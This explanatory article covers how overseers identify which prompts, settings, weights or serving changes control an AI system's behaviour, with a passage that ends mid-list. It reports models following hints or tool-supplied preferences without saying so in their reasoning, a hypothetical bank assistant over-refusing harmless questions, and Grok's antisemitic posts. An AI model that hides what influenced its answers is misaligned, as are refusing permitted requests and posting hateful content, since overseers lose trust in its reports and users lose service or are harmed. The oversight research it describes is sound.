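# Identifying the parameters that control the behaviour of learned AI systems

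## What it means for a parameter to control a behaviour

A learned AI system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. A developer chooses the data, the general shape of the program and a training procedure, which then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program performs well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers design only this process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. When the system behaves badly, the overseer (the person, team or auditing program responsible for noticing and correcting the behaviour) has to find out whether to change the wording of an instruction, a setting, some of the training data or some of the numbers inside the program, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.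 Work on this problem draws on mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks, and on causal inference and AI auditing.

### The parts of a model

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a particular input.

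Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the list for "she" can take up information from a name ten words earlier. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately, and researchers have traced much of the recall of facts to these blocks. Both kinds of component add their output to the list they received, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its state after layer ℓ as

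h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the list for the input and each bracket holds what one layer added. Since the total is a sum, a researcher can take out one term, or put another in its place, and see what happens to the output. The later terms then change as well, because each depends on the total below it.

Many neurons in an MLP respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often study directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a pattern across many activations whose strength in a given run is a single number that researchers can read, raise or lower. Researchers also train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Some concepts do not fit a single direction, and Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation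 that holds in some settings. A circuit is a larger unit, a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the source of a given behaviour.

### What an overseer can set

External parameters lie outside the weights and include the prompt, the system instruction (text that the deploying company places before every conversation) and sampling settings such as temperature, which governs how often the model picks a less probable token. Systems that search documents or use tools have more external parameters. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a guide to investigating incidents, lists the document stores from which a system retrieves text and the configuration that coordinates its parts. Training data also lies outside the model, but it acts only through the weights, so deleting a document from the training set has no effect until someone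 retrains the model.

Internal parameters are the weights, components, activations and directions. An edit to a weight affects every later input, while an edit to an activation or a direction lasts for only one run unless the operator builds it into the serving software.

### Control as a difference under intervention

A parameter X controls a behaviour B if setting X to another value, with the rest held fixed, changes how often B occurs. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, there are two values x and x′ for which

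P(B | do(X = x)) ≠ P(B | do(X = x′)).

The "do" means that somebody set X. Without it, P(B | X = x) is the frequency of B in those cases where X happened to have the value x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of philosophical theories based on the same idea, which treat causes as means of manipulating effects. A longstanding objection is that these theories are circular, because intervening is already causing something. This is a problem for anyone who wants to define causation in other terms, but it matters much less to an overseer who wants to know which setting to change.

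Suppose a bank's assistant refuses too many harmless questions, and the overseer suspects a line in the system instruction that tells it to be cautious. The logs hold 1,000 questions, half of them asked with the line in place and half without. The assistant refused 34% of the questions with the line and 11% of those without it, a difference of 23 percentage points. But the bank had used the line mainly on its investment pages. Of the 500 questions with the line, 400 were about investments, against 100 of the other 500, and the assistant refuses investment questions more often in any case. So the overseer replays all 1,000 questions twice, once with the line and once without:

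- On the 500 investment questions, the assistant refuses 40% with the line and 35% without.
- On the 500 others, it refuses 10% with the line and 5% without.

Over the whole set, P(B | do(X = line present)) is 0.25 and P(B | do(X = line absent)) is 0.20. The line does control refusal, but it changes the probability by only 5 percentage points.

An overseer could have worked this out from the logs if they knew that topic was the only other difference between the two groups, but the logs do not contain that information. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models of the standard kind, observational data do not determine the results of interventions.

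"The rest held fixed" covers only what X does not influence, such as the questions, the weights and the temperature. Activations further along in the computation must be free to change, because X acts through them. Whether X counts as controlling the behaviour also depends on the inputs and on the values of X that the overseer tries. If X is an internal activation, the researcher must also choose whether to replace it with zero, its average, or its value from another run. For this reason, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes the choice of interventions part of a causal claim, and the reported figure is an average over the chosen interventions.

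### Five claims behind one word

The definition asks only for some difference. People who say that a parameter "controls" or "is responsible for" a behaviour often mean something stronger, or have shown something weaker. Five claims are in play:

1. X correlates with B. The frequency P(B | X = x) varies with x in the data at hand.
2. X is necessary for B. In cases where B occurs, taking X away stops it.
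3. X is sufficient for B. Putting X in place brings B about in cases where it would not otherwise have occurred.
4. X affects B and little else. For every other behaviour C that the overseer cares about, P(C | do(X = x)) hardly moves.
5. The effect of changing X is predictable. The overseer can state P(B | do(X = x)) in advance, for values and inputs not yet tried.

Each can hold when others do not. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If someone can predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse, those activations contain information about refusal. But an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal, in which case changing the layer under study might not affect refusal.

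When parts of a network are redundant, each can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs a case in which several parts each carry enough signal to flip the output. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, flips the output with any one of these parts, so each is sufficient. Ablating any one of them, by removing or neutralising it, moves the output only half as far as a flip requires, so none is necessary. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would therefore report the same part as important or idle depending on the test. The case is synthetic, but the paper cites work on real language models in which other pathways could produce the same behaviour.

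Parameters that are necessary for a behaviour but not specific to it are easier to find. Deleting every attention head in a language model stops it from refusing requests, but also from answering questions, because information can no longer pass from one position in the text to another. The heads together are necessary for refusal, but no overseer would delete them all just to stop the model refusing.

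Predictability is the most demanding of the five. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as more precise control. An intervention that succeeds on one set of prompts falls well short of that. Barez and colleagues note that identifying and causally validating a mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour, and that an intervention that works on one model may fail on another. Several quite different explanations may also fit the same evidence.

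In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The count depends on a mapping from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels of causal evidence, so it measures loose wording and does not show that half the findings are wrong.

An overseer needs different claims for different jobs. To diagnose why a fault occurred in particular cases, the overseer needs to establish necessity, such as whether the assistant would have refused this customer without that line. Where the overseer can rerun the same input with the same random seed, they can answer this directly for the system as a whole. It is harder to answer for a component deep inside, because other components respond to the change, and Joshi and colleagues point out that the answer then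 depends on a model of what to hold fixed. Sufficiency also helps with diagnosis, since if a cause reproduces the fault in a clean run, the overseer knows where to expect the fault again. Correlation can only narrow the list of possible causes, although it may be enough for an alarm that flags risky conversations for a person to read.

For repair, the new setting must be sufficient for the behaviour the overseer wants, leave other behaviour unchanged, and have a predictable effect on future inputs. It does not have to address the original cause. An overseer may suppress a fault that came from bad training data by adding one sentence to the system instruction, although the absence of that sentence does not explain how the fault arose. Conversely, a correct diagnosis may identify weights that are unsuitable for repair because the model needs them for many other tasks. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*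 (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) pairs locating components with diagnosis and steering them with intervention. This division is convenient, but a diagnosis that rests on necessity also requires interventions.

### What oversight requires

The case for identifying parameters at all rests on what oversight is for. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if four conditions hold:

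- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

These four conditions come from conceptual analysis, not from trials of overseers at work. The paper allows that a different purpose might give a different account, and it treats effectiveness as a matter of degree. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could reliably reduce a risk without all four.

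Identifying the parameters that control a behaviour helps give an overseer epistemic access and causal power. Sterz and colleagues say that epistemic access requires knowing which means of influencing the system exist and what using them would do. A tested claim that X controls B provides such knowledge. On causal power, they warn against "pseudo-options", means of influence that only seem to work, such as a stop button that malfunctions. An instruction that the model ignores is also a pseudo-option, as is a direction that correlates with the fault but has no effect on it. Only an intervention can distinguish these from working controls. Self-control and fitting intentions depend on the overseer and the conditions of the job (sleep, boredom, conflicting duties), so discoveries about the model cannot provide them.

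Other accounts link knowledge and influence in a similar way. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat the capacity to intervene as dependent on both. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) recall the control theory result that controllability depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. They reserve "control" for measures people take before or during operation to prevent failures, and use "oversight" mostly for governance and for review afterwards. Either kind of measure can correct a system only through a parameter that affects its behaviour.

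Which parameters count as controlling a behaviour depends on who is overseeing the system. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist can correct one patient's report, while the designers, who watch the system's performance over many patients, can retrain the system.

### Four levels of access

An overseer can test only the parameters within reach. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box, white-box and "outside-the-box" access, which correspond roughly to four levels:

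| Level | What the overseer can observe | What the overseer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The system's answers to chosen inputs | Prompts, and any instructions or settings that the interface exposes |
| Activations | In addition, token probabilities and the numbers inside a run | In addition, activations and directions, if the interface allows writing as well as reading |
| Weights | In addition, the weights, and how the output responds to small changes in them | In addition, any component or weight, by direct edit or by further training |
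| Training process | In addition, training data, training settings and earlier versions of the model | In addition, the data and the procedure, by training again |

An overseer who sees only a model's outputs can test all five claims about a prompt but none about a neuron. Reading activations lets the overseer test claims of correlation about the model's internals, but testing claims of necessity and sufficiency about them requires permission to change them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares the black-box auditor to someone who may crash-test a car, and the auditor with the weights to someone who may also inspect every component.

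Each of the first three levels includes the ones below it, since anyone who has the weights can compute the activations and the outputs. The training process fits this order less neatly. An outside auditor may receive documents about the training data without seeing the weights, and a company that has both may still be unable to afford a second training run to test a suspicion.

Papers define the usual names for these levels differently. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, grey-box access can include activations. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, the term describes a company that deploys somebody else's model and has the logs and system prompts but nothing from inside the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies further training on the evaluator's own data as grey-box,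 while the 2024 scheme classifies it as white-box. Saying that evaluators had "grey-box access" therefore doesn't specify what they could change.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations are done with black-box access, so many overseers can test only the external parameters.

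## Testing prompts, instructions and settings

The basic tool for testing external parameters is the counterfactual edit, a change to one part of the input that shows whether that part causes the behaviour. The procedure is short:

1. Define the behaviour as a yes-or-no question that a reader can answer from a single response.
2. Sample many responses to the original input and record the share that get a yes.
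3. Change one part of the input and leave everything else as it was.
4. Sample the same number of responses to the edited input, under the same settings.
5. Compare the two shares.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) used this procedure to find out why a model misread some code. The researchers asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9, as if max were an upper limit. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 responses.

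Gemma was still wrong 93% of the time when the script was cut down to the function alone, so the surrounding code did not cause the error. Adding a comment that explained each parameter only reduced the error rate to 73%. The error was more common when the parameter names suggested limits more strongly. It appeared in 57% of responses with the names "upper" and "lower", and in 20% with "range" and "offset".

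The wording of the yes-or-no question can affect whether an edit appears to work. In this case a response that didn't state the range counted as free of the error, so an edit that led Gemma to leave the range out would have seemed to correct the error. Overseers can guard against this by settling the question's wording before they start editing, and by reading some of the responses as well as counting them.

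### How many responses are enough

Because sampling is partly random, the overseer learns very little from comparing one response before the edit with one after it. Gemma gets the range right about 13% of the time with no edit, so someone who changed an irrelevant line and looked at one new response would have the same chance of seeing the fault disappear.

The standard error of a share p measured over n responses is √(p(1 − p)/n), and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an approximate 95% interval. For 1 in 30 that interval runs from −3% to 10%, and a rate cannot be negative. Wilson's interval works better near 0% and 100%:

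[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval for the error rate is 70% to 95% under the original names and 0.6% to 17% under the new ones. Newcombe's method combines these into an interval of 62 to 92 percentage points for the observed fall of 83 points. Thirty responses are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but enough to show that it exists.

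Smaller effects are harder to detect. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, two batches of 30 responses to the same prompt can easily differ by 25 points, and two batches of 10 by 44 points. The system instruction in the bank example raised refusals from 20% to 25%. An overseer needs roughly 1,100 responses in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Testing many edits also increases the risk of a false positive. If 15 irrelevant edits are each tested at the usual 5% level, there is a 54% chance that at least one will appear to have an effect.

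These intervals also apply only to the prompt tested, so thirty responses about one script do not show how often parameter names mislead Gemma elsewhere. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) built 5,000 prompts from 100 scenarios and computed its intervals by resampling whole scenarios. Responses to the same scenario resemble one another, so treating each as independent would have overstated the precision.

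### CHIVE

Karvonen and colleagues did not come across the randomNum error by hand. It came from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that finds odd behaviours and tests explanations for them automatically. For its evaluation data it works in four steps:

1. Sample. The target model produces 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
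2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. Cases that score at least 3 go forward if the behaviour occurs in at least 30% of responses. The screener also writes the yes-or-no question, which then stays fixed.
3. Investigate. Opus, now working as an agent, runs 10 to 15 edits, some of them meant to refute rival explanations. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
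4. Verify. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation, from 1 to 10. CHIVE averages five such scores and keeps investigations that reach 8.

The researchers use the measured outcomes of the edits as ground truth, rather than the agent's written explanations, because many of those are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They take up to four claims from each investigation. Each claim is that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and as false if it was 15 or less, and discard any claim in between.

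With 30 responses on each side, chance alone would rarely produce a 50-point change. The 15-point threshold is less reliable, because an edit that really moved a rate from 65% to 35% would show a change of 15 points or less about one time in nine. A few of the "false" labels are therefore likely to be wrong. The 50-point threshold also excludes rare behaviours. A fault that occurs in 30% of responses cannot fall by 50 points, and many faults that worry overseers are rarer than that.

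The claims then go through three filters. The first keeps only claims with a concrete mechanism, which removes patterns such as a story's protagonist changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after trivial rewording. In the second, an agent repeats each edit from a description, and the third removes edits that changed more than one thing. About 90% of claims pass each of these two filters. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after filtering and after balancing true claims against false ones. The final set therefore favours behaviours with a tidy explanation, although the main conclusions held when the researchers repeated their tests on all 4,433.

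An investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models, not counting the cost of running the target model. Of this, $0.96 was spent on investigating and $0.75 on checking the explanation. A lighter version, with 10 responses per rate and a single judge score, cost about $0.90.

### Predicting the effect of an edit from activations

The CHIVE claims also offer a way to test tools that read a model's activations. If such a tool reveals why a model behaved as it did, it ought to help someone predict what an edit would do. Karvonen and colleagues gave an agent, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some runs the agent could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

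- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. The agent chose a stretch of the transcript and a question.
- A natural-language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consists of two language models trained together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The agent received descriptions for up to 32 tokens per call.
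- A sparse autoencoder returned the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with a short label for each.

None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. The researchers scored the agent by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the Gemma claims, it scored 0.814 from the transcript alone, 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder. The tools were no more useful when Qwen3-8B was the target, or when GPT-5.5 made the predictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. Allowing more calls made no difference, and neither did a night of automated prompt tuning by Claude Fable 5.

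The paper's explanation is that the tools report which concepts are present but almost never how one leads to another. Among 479 claims where the edit changed Gemma's behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only three. Vaguer clues were common, but they mostly repeated what the agent could already read in the transcript.

Sometimes the output was misleading. In one case Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video platform, and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default value of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at the name's tokens were about famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. The agent had leaned towards the right answer when it had only the transcript.

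Auditors have had more success using the same kinds of tools on planted behaviours. The narrow training that plants a behaviour often leaves content in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can notice it as an anomaly. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so it does not stand out in this way.

An important limit of the test is that the agent's tools were read-only. The researchers barred the agent from editing the prompt because it could then run the experiment whose result it was meant to predict. They also barred steering and activation patching, which come close to doing the same. The result is therefore not evidence against methods that intervene on activations. It also doesn't show how well a read-only method could do at best, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

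The test also covers only behaviours whose causes a prompt edit can expose, and these are the cases where an overseer least needs to look inside the model. The paper treats the test as a stand-in for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but did not write that down. Failure on the easier questions suggests failure on the harder ones but does not prove it.

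Some researchers defend these tools as sources of hypotheses that other methods can check. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to show that the tools add nothing, but they suggest that overseers lack ways to choose between explanations more often than they lack explanations.

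### Settings that act together

Changing one thing at a time can give the wrong answer when two parameters act together. The randomNum investigation included edits that replaced only one of the two names, with these error rates:

| | Second parameter called "min" | Second parameter has a neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| First parameter called "max" | 87% | 7% |
| First parameter has a neutral name | 17% | 3% |

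Starting from neutral names, which give a 3% error rate, adding "max" raises the rate by 4 points and adding "min" raises it by 14. If these effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 21%, but it is 87%. Starting from the original names, removing "max" lowers the rate by 70 points and removing "min" lowers it by 80. These reductions sum to 150 points, but removing both lowers the rate by only 84. Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it here as the effect of adding "max" when "min" is present, minus its effect when "min" is absent: (87 − 17) − (7 − 3) = 66 points. The neutral names varied between cells, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.

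Two instructions can also together cause a fault that neither causes alone. Suppose a bank tells its assistant to quote the relevant clause of a contract in full and to keep every answer under 60 words. Given both instructions, the assistant shortens the clauses and presents the result as a quotation. An overseer who starts with an empty system instruction and tests each line separately will find no fault with either instruction.

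Removing one line at a time from the faulty version would catch this pair. But it would miss redundant causes, such as two lines that are each enough to make the assistant refuse, because removing one leaves the other in place.

An overseer could avoid both mistakes by testing every combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each on/off setting added. Twenty such settings have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and testing them all with 30 responses each would take more than 31 million responses. Changing the settings one at a time takes only 21 configurations, but leaves all 190 pairs of settings untested.

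A factorial design varies the settings together in a balanced pattern. A full factorial design tests every combination, as the table above does for two names, and recovers the average effect of each setting and every interaction. In the table, calling the first parameter "max" has an effect of 70 points with one second name and 4 with the other, an average of 37. Because the effect depends so much on the second name, the interaction has to be reported along with the average.

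When there are many settings, testing a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations is usually enough. For 20 on/off settings, a standard design of 512 configurations can estimate all 20 average effects and all 190 pairwise interactions, provided that interactions among three or more settings are negligible. If they are not, the analysis will attribute them to unrelated pairs of settings.

Such a design also gives more precise estimates from about the same number of responses. With one response from each of the 512 configurations, the estimate for each setting compares 256 responses with 256 others, and its 95% margin is at most about 9 points. With 504 responses spread evenly over the 21 one-at-a-time configurations, each estimate compares 24 responses with 24 others, and the margin is up to 28 points. Pairwise interactions are harder to measure, with a margin of up to about 17 points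 even in the 512-configuration design.

The averages include many configurations that nobody intends to use. So an overseer who finds a suspicious setting or pair of settings this way should test it again in the configuration that customers use.

### Asking the model what changed its answer

Asking the model would take much less work. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and an overseer might hope to find the cause of the answer there. Researchers test this by asking the model a question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the answer changes to B, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

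In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning for 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that changed to the hinted option after a text hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) and had little relation to the number of parameters active for each token. Models acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

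These figures depend heavily on how the responses are judged. The 69.7% comes from Claude Sonnet 4's judgments, while a keyword search that sends doubtful cases to a panel of three models gives 82.6%. The gap is wider for the professor hint, with 53.9% from Sonnet and 97.3% from the second method. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view.

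Changes in the hints also affect the results. Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young found 74.8% for the same model. He attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. He ran each condition only once, so some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint.

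An overseer who sees only the final answer is less likely to see the hint acknowledged. Using a rough keyword count, Young found some acknowledgement in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Gema and colleagues apply a stricter test. They check whether the reasoning states a decision to tailor the answer, because a trace can mention a user's political views once in passing while the answer follows them throughout. They tested 15 open-weight models. Their factorial design varied whether the preference appeared in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as an email search, and whether it was stated outright or left for the model to infer.

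All 15 models stated the decision more often when the preference came in the user's message than when it came from a tool, and more often when it was explicit than when it was implicit. The user's message and the tool used the same explicit text and the same implicit text, so wording cannot explain the difference between user and tool. Wording could contribute to the difference between explicit and implicit preferences, because those texts necessarily differ, but a gap of 13 to 14 points remained after adjustment for how clear each text was.

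The risk to an overseer also depends on how often the model follows the preference. Gema and colleagues therefore multiply the share of answers that follow it by the share of those answers whose reasoning does not state the decision. The result was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for preferences delivered by a tool than for those in the user's message. This is a problem for overseers of AI agents, because agents get much of their information from tools.

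They also tested whether an instruction or a setting would fix the problem. Telling models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap between user and tool on seven models and widened it on four. On the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because their reasoning about user messages became less open. With more reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B's rate of unstated tailoring fell by 5 to 12 points between the medium and high settings, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no detectable difference. An instruction that makes one model more open therefore needs testing on another model before anyone relies on it there.

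Some researchers argue that hint experiments make reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives examples in which the reasoning never mentions the hint but visibly changes because of it. In one, the model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, and so arrives at the hinted answer. The trace shows the steps that led to the answer but not what prompted them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A model may need hardly any reasoning to answer a multiple-choice question when the answer is supplied.

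This is a fair defence of reasoning as a record of intermediate steps. But an overseer who wants to know which input to change needs the trace to show the cause, and a trace can fail to show it even when no hint has been planted. In one CHIVE investigation, Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. In its reasoning, it attributed this choice to the programme's popularity. When the researchers moved the title from the top of the list to the end, the model included it in only 4 of 30 responses.

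### Training models to predict their own response

Researchers can train models to give better reports. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets a second model predict how the first would answer a different version of the question. If the reasoning fails this test, the model rewrites it to state a hint's influence, and they train on the successful rewrites. The training discourages the model from concealing that it followed a hint, but not from following it.

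The method works well on planted hints. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers that a monitor could identify from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Instructing a model to be faithful, or raising its reasoning effort, achieved much less. The gains on more general changes to a question, such as asking about a different entity, were only about 2 points. The researchers trained separately for hints and for general changes, and saw no transfer between the two. The method also did little for hints that argue against an option, raising the combined score for catching influence and avoiding false alarms from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of one.

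A model can also learn to say whether its response would change without the hint. The correct answers describe the model as it was before this training, but the training may change its behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, added a penalty that kept Qwen3-8B close to its original behaviour while it learned. Its behaviour still drifted somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time on hinted exam questions, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

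Karvonen and colleagues tried a broader version, using claims from CHIVE instead of planted hints. Before training, neither model gave useful answers about hints. Qwen3-8B almost always answered that removing the hint would change its response, while Qwen3.5-397B hardly ever did. The researchers then trained each model on about 40,000 claims about its own behaviour, none of them aimed at the hint experiments.

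When a user had stated an opinion, the smaller model now recognised 82% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its answer, with false alarms in 9%. The larger model recognised only 11%. Both did much better on unseen CHIVE claims, including claims from a different source of conversations, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

That comparison raises the question of whether the models had learned to inspect themselves, so the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on claims about itself and on claims about the other. A model with private information about its own workings should predict itself better than an outside model trained on the same data. For both models, the outside model did just as well. The matter is not settled, because an earlier study had found such an advantage with the same two models on hint questions.

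A model that could explain its behaviour without being given a particular claim to consider would be more valuable, since it might point to a cause that the overseer had not thought of. Training on CHIVE's written explanations gave mixed results. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but made stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations gave specific causes with confidence and were often wrong.

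## Finding which change caused a fault in a deployed system

An overseer who edits a prompt knows which change to suspect if the model then misbehaves. But when a live system starts to misbehave, dozens of things may have changed since it last worked well, many of them outside the prompt. Developers adjust training signals, the scores that determine which responses training makes more likely. They also adjust the serving software, which sends each request to a machine, runs the computation, picks the tokens and decides how much of a conversation the model receives. Both are external parameters. A change to the serving software can make a model behave worse even if its weights have not changed.

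Software engineers have a routine for faults that an earlier version did not have, and it carries over to AI systems:

1. List everything that changed since the system last behaved well, including changes that nobody expected to matter.
2. Run the same test on the last good version and on the current one, to confirm that they differ.
3. Revert the changes, singly and in groups, and repeat the test each time.
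4. Put the suspected change back into the good version and check that the fault returns.

Reverting a change tests whether it is necessary for the fault, and adding it to the earlier, working version tests whether it is sufficient. Developers under pressure may instead roll back the whole update. This can stop the harm quickly, but it shows only that the cause was somewhere in the update.

### Bisection

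When the order of the changes is known, an overseer can use bisection to find the one that caused the fault, without reverting them one by one. Suppose 64 changes separate the last good version from the faulty one. The overseer first tests the version that contains only the first 32. If it has the fault, the change responsible is among those 32, and otherwise it is among the later 32. Each test halves the number of candidates, so six tests are enough, because 2⁶ = 64.

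The count is right only if a single change caused the fault. If changes 20 and 50 cause it only in combination, every version before change 50 works, so bisection ends at change 50. Reverting change 50 removes the fault but leaves change 20 in place, where it may combine badly with a later change. The overseer can find change 20 by keeping change 50 and bisecting the 49 changes before it, which takes about six more tests. That is far fewer than testing all 2,016 pairs, but it works only if the changes can be applied out of order. If either change alone is enough to cause the fault, bisection finds change 20, and the fault remains after the overseer reverts it.

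Bisection also depends on every test result being correct, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each test has a 5% chance of error, all six are correct only 74% of the time. Small effects therefore need large samples at every step.

### Faults in instructions

Instructions are the easiest of these parameters to test, because removing a line takes almost no work. On 8 July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without any prompting. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before had brought deprecated instructions back into use. Staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on the wording and blamed three lines, which told Grok not to fear offending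 people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

xAI gave no rates with and without each line, so readers cannot tell whether any one of them was sufficient or whether the fault needed all three. The company also claimed that the lines led Grok to ignore its core values for the sake of engagement. Removing lines can show that they mattered, but not that they worked in this way.

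Anthropic found a much smaller effect by the same method in Claude Code, its programming assistant. On 16 April 2026 it added a line to the system instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the instruction and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. It attributes the harm to the line combined with other prompt changes, which it does not name. It gives no margin of error, and a 3% drop in one evaluation out of many could be partly chance.

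### Faults in serving software

In early August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) recounts, found three overlapping bugs:

- Misrouting. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised the share on 29 August, and it reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a far worse time than others.
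- Corrupted output. From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.
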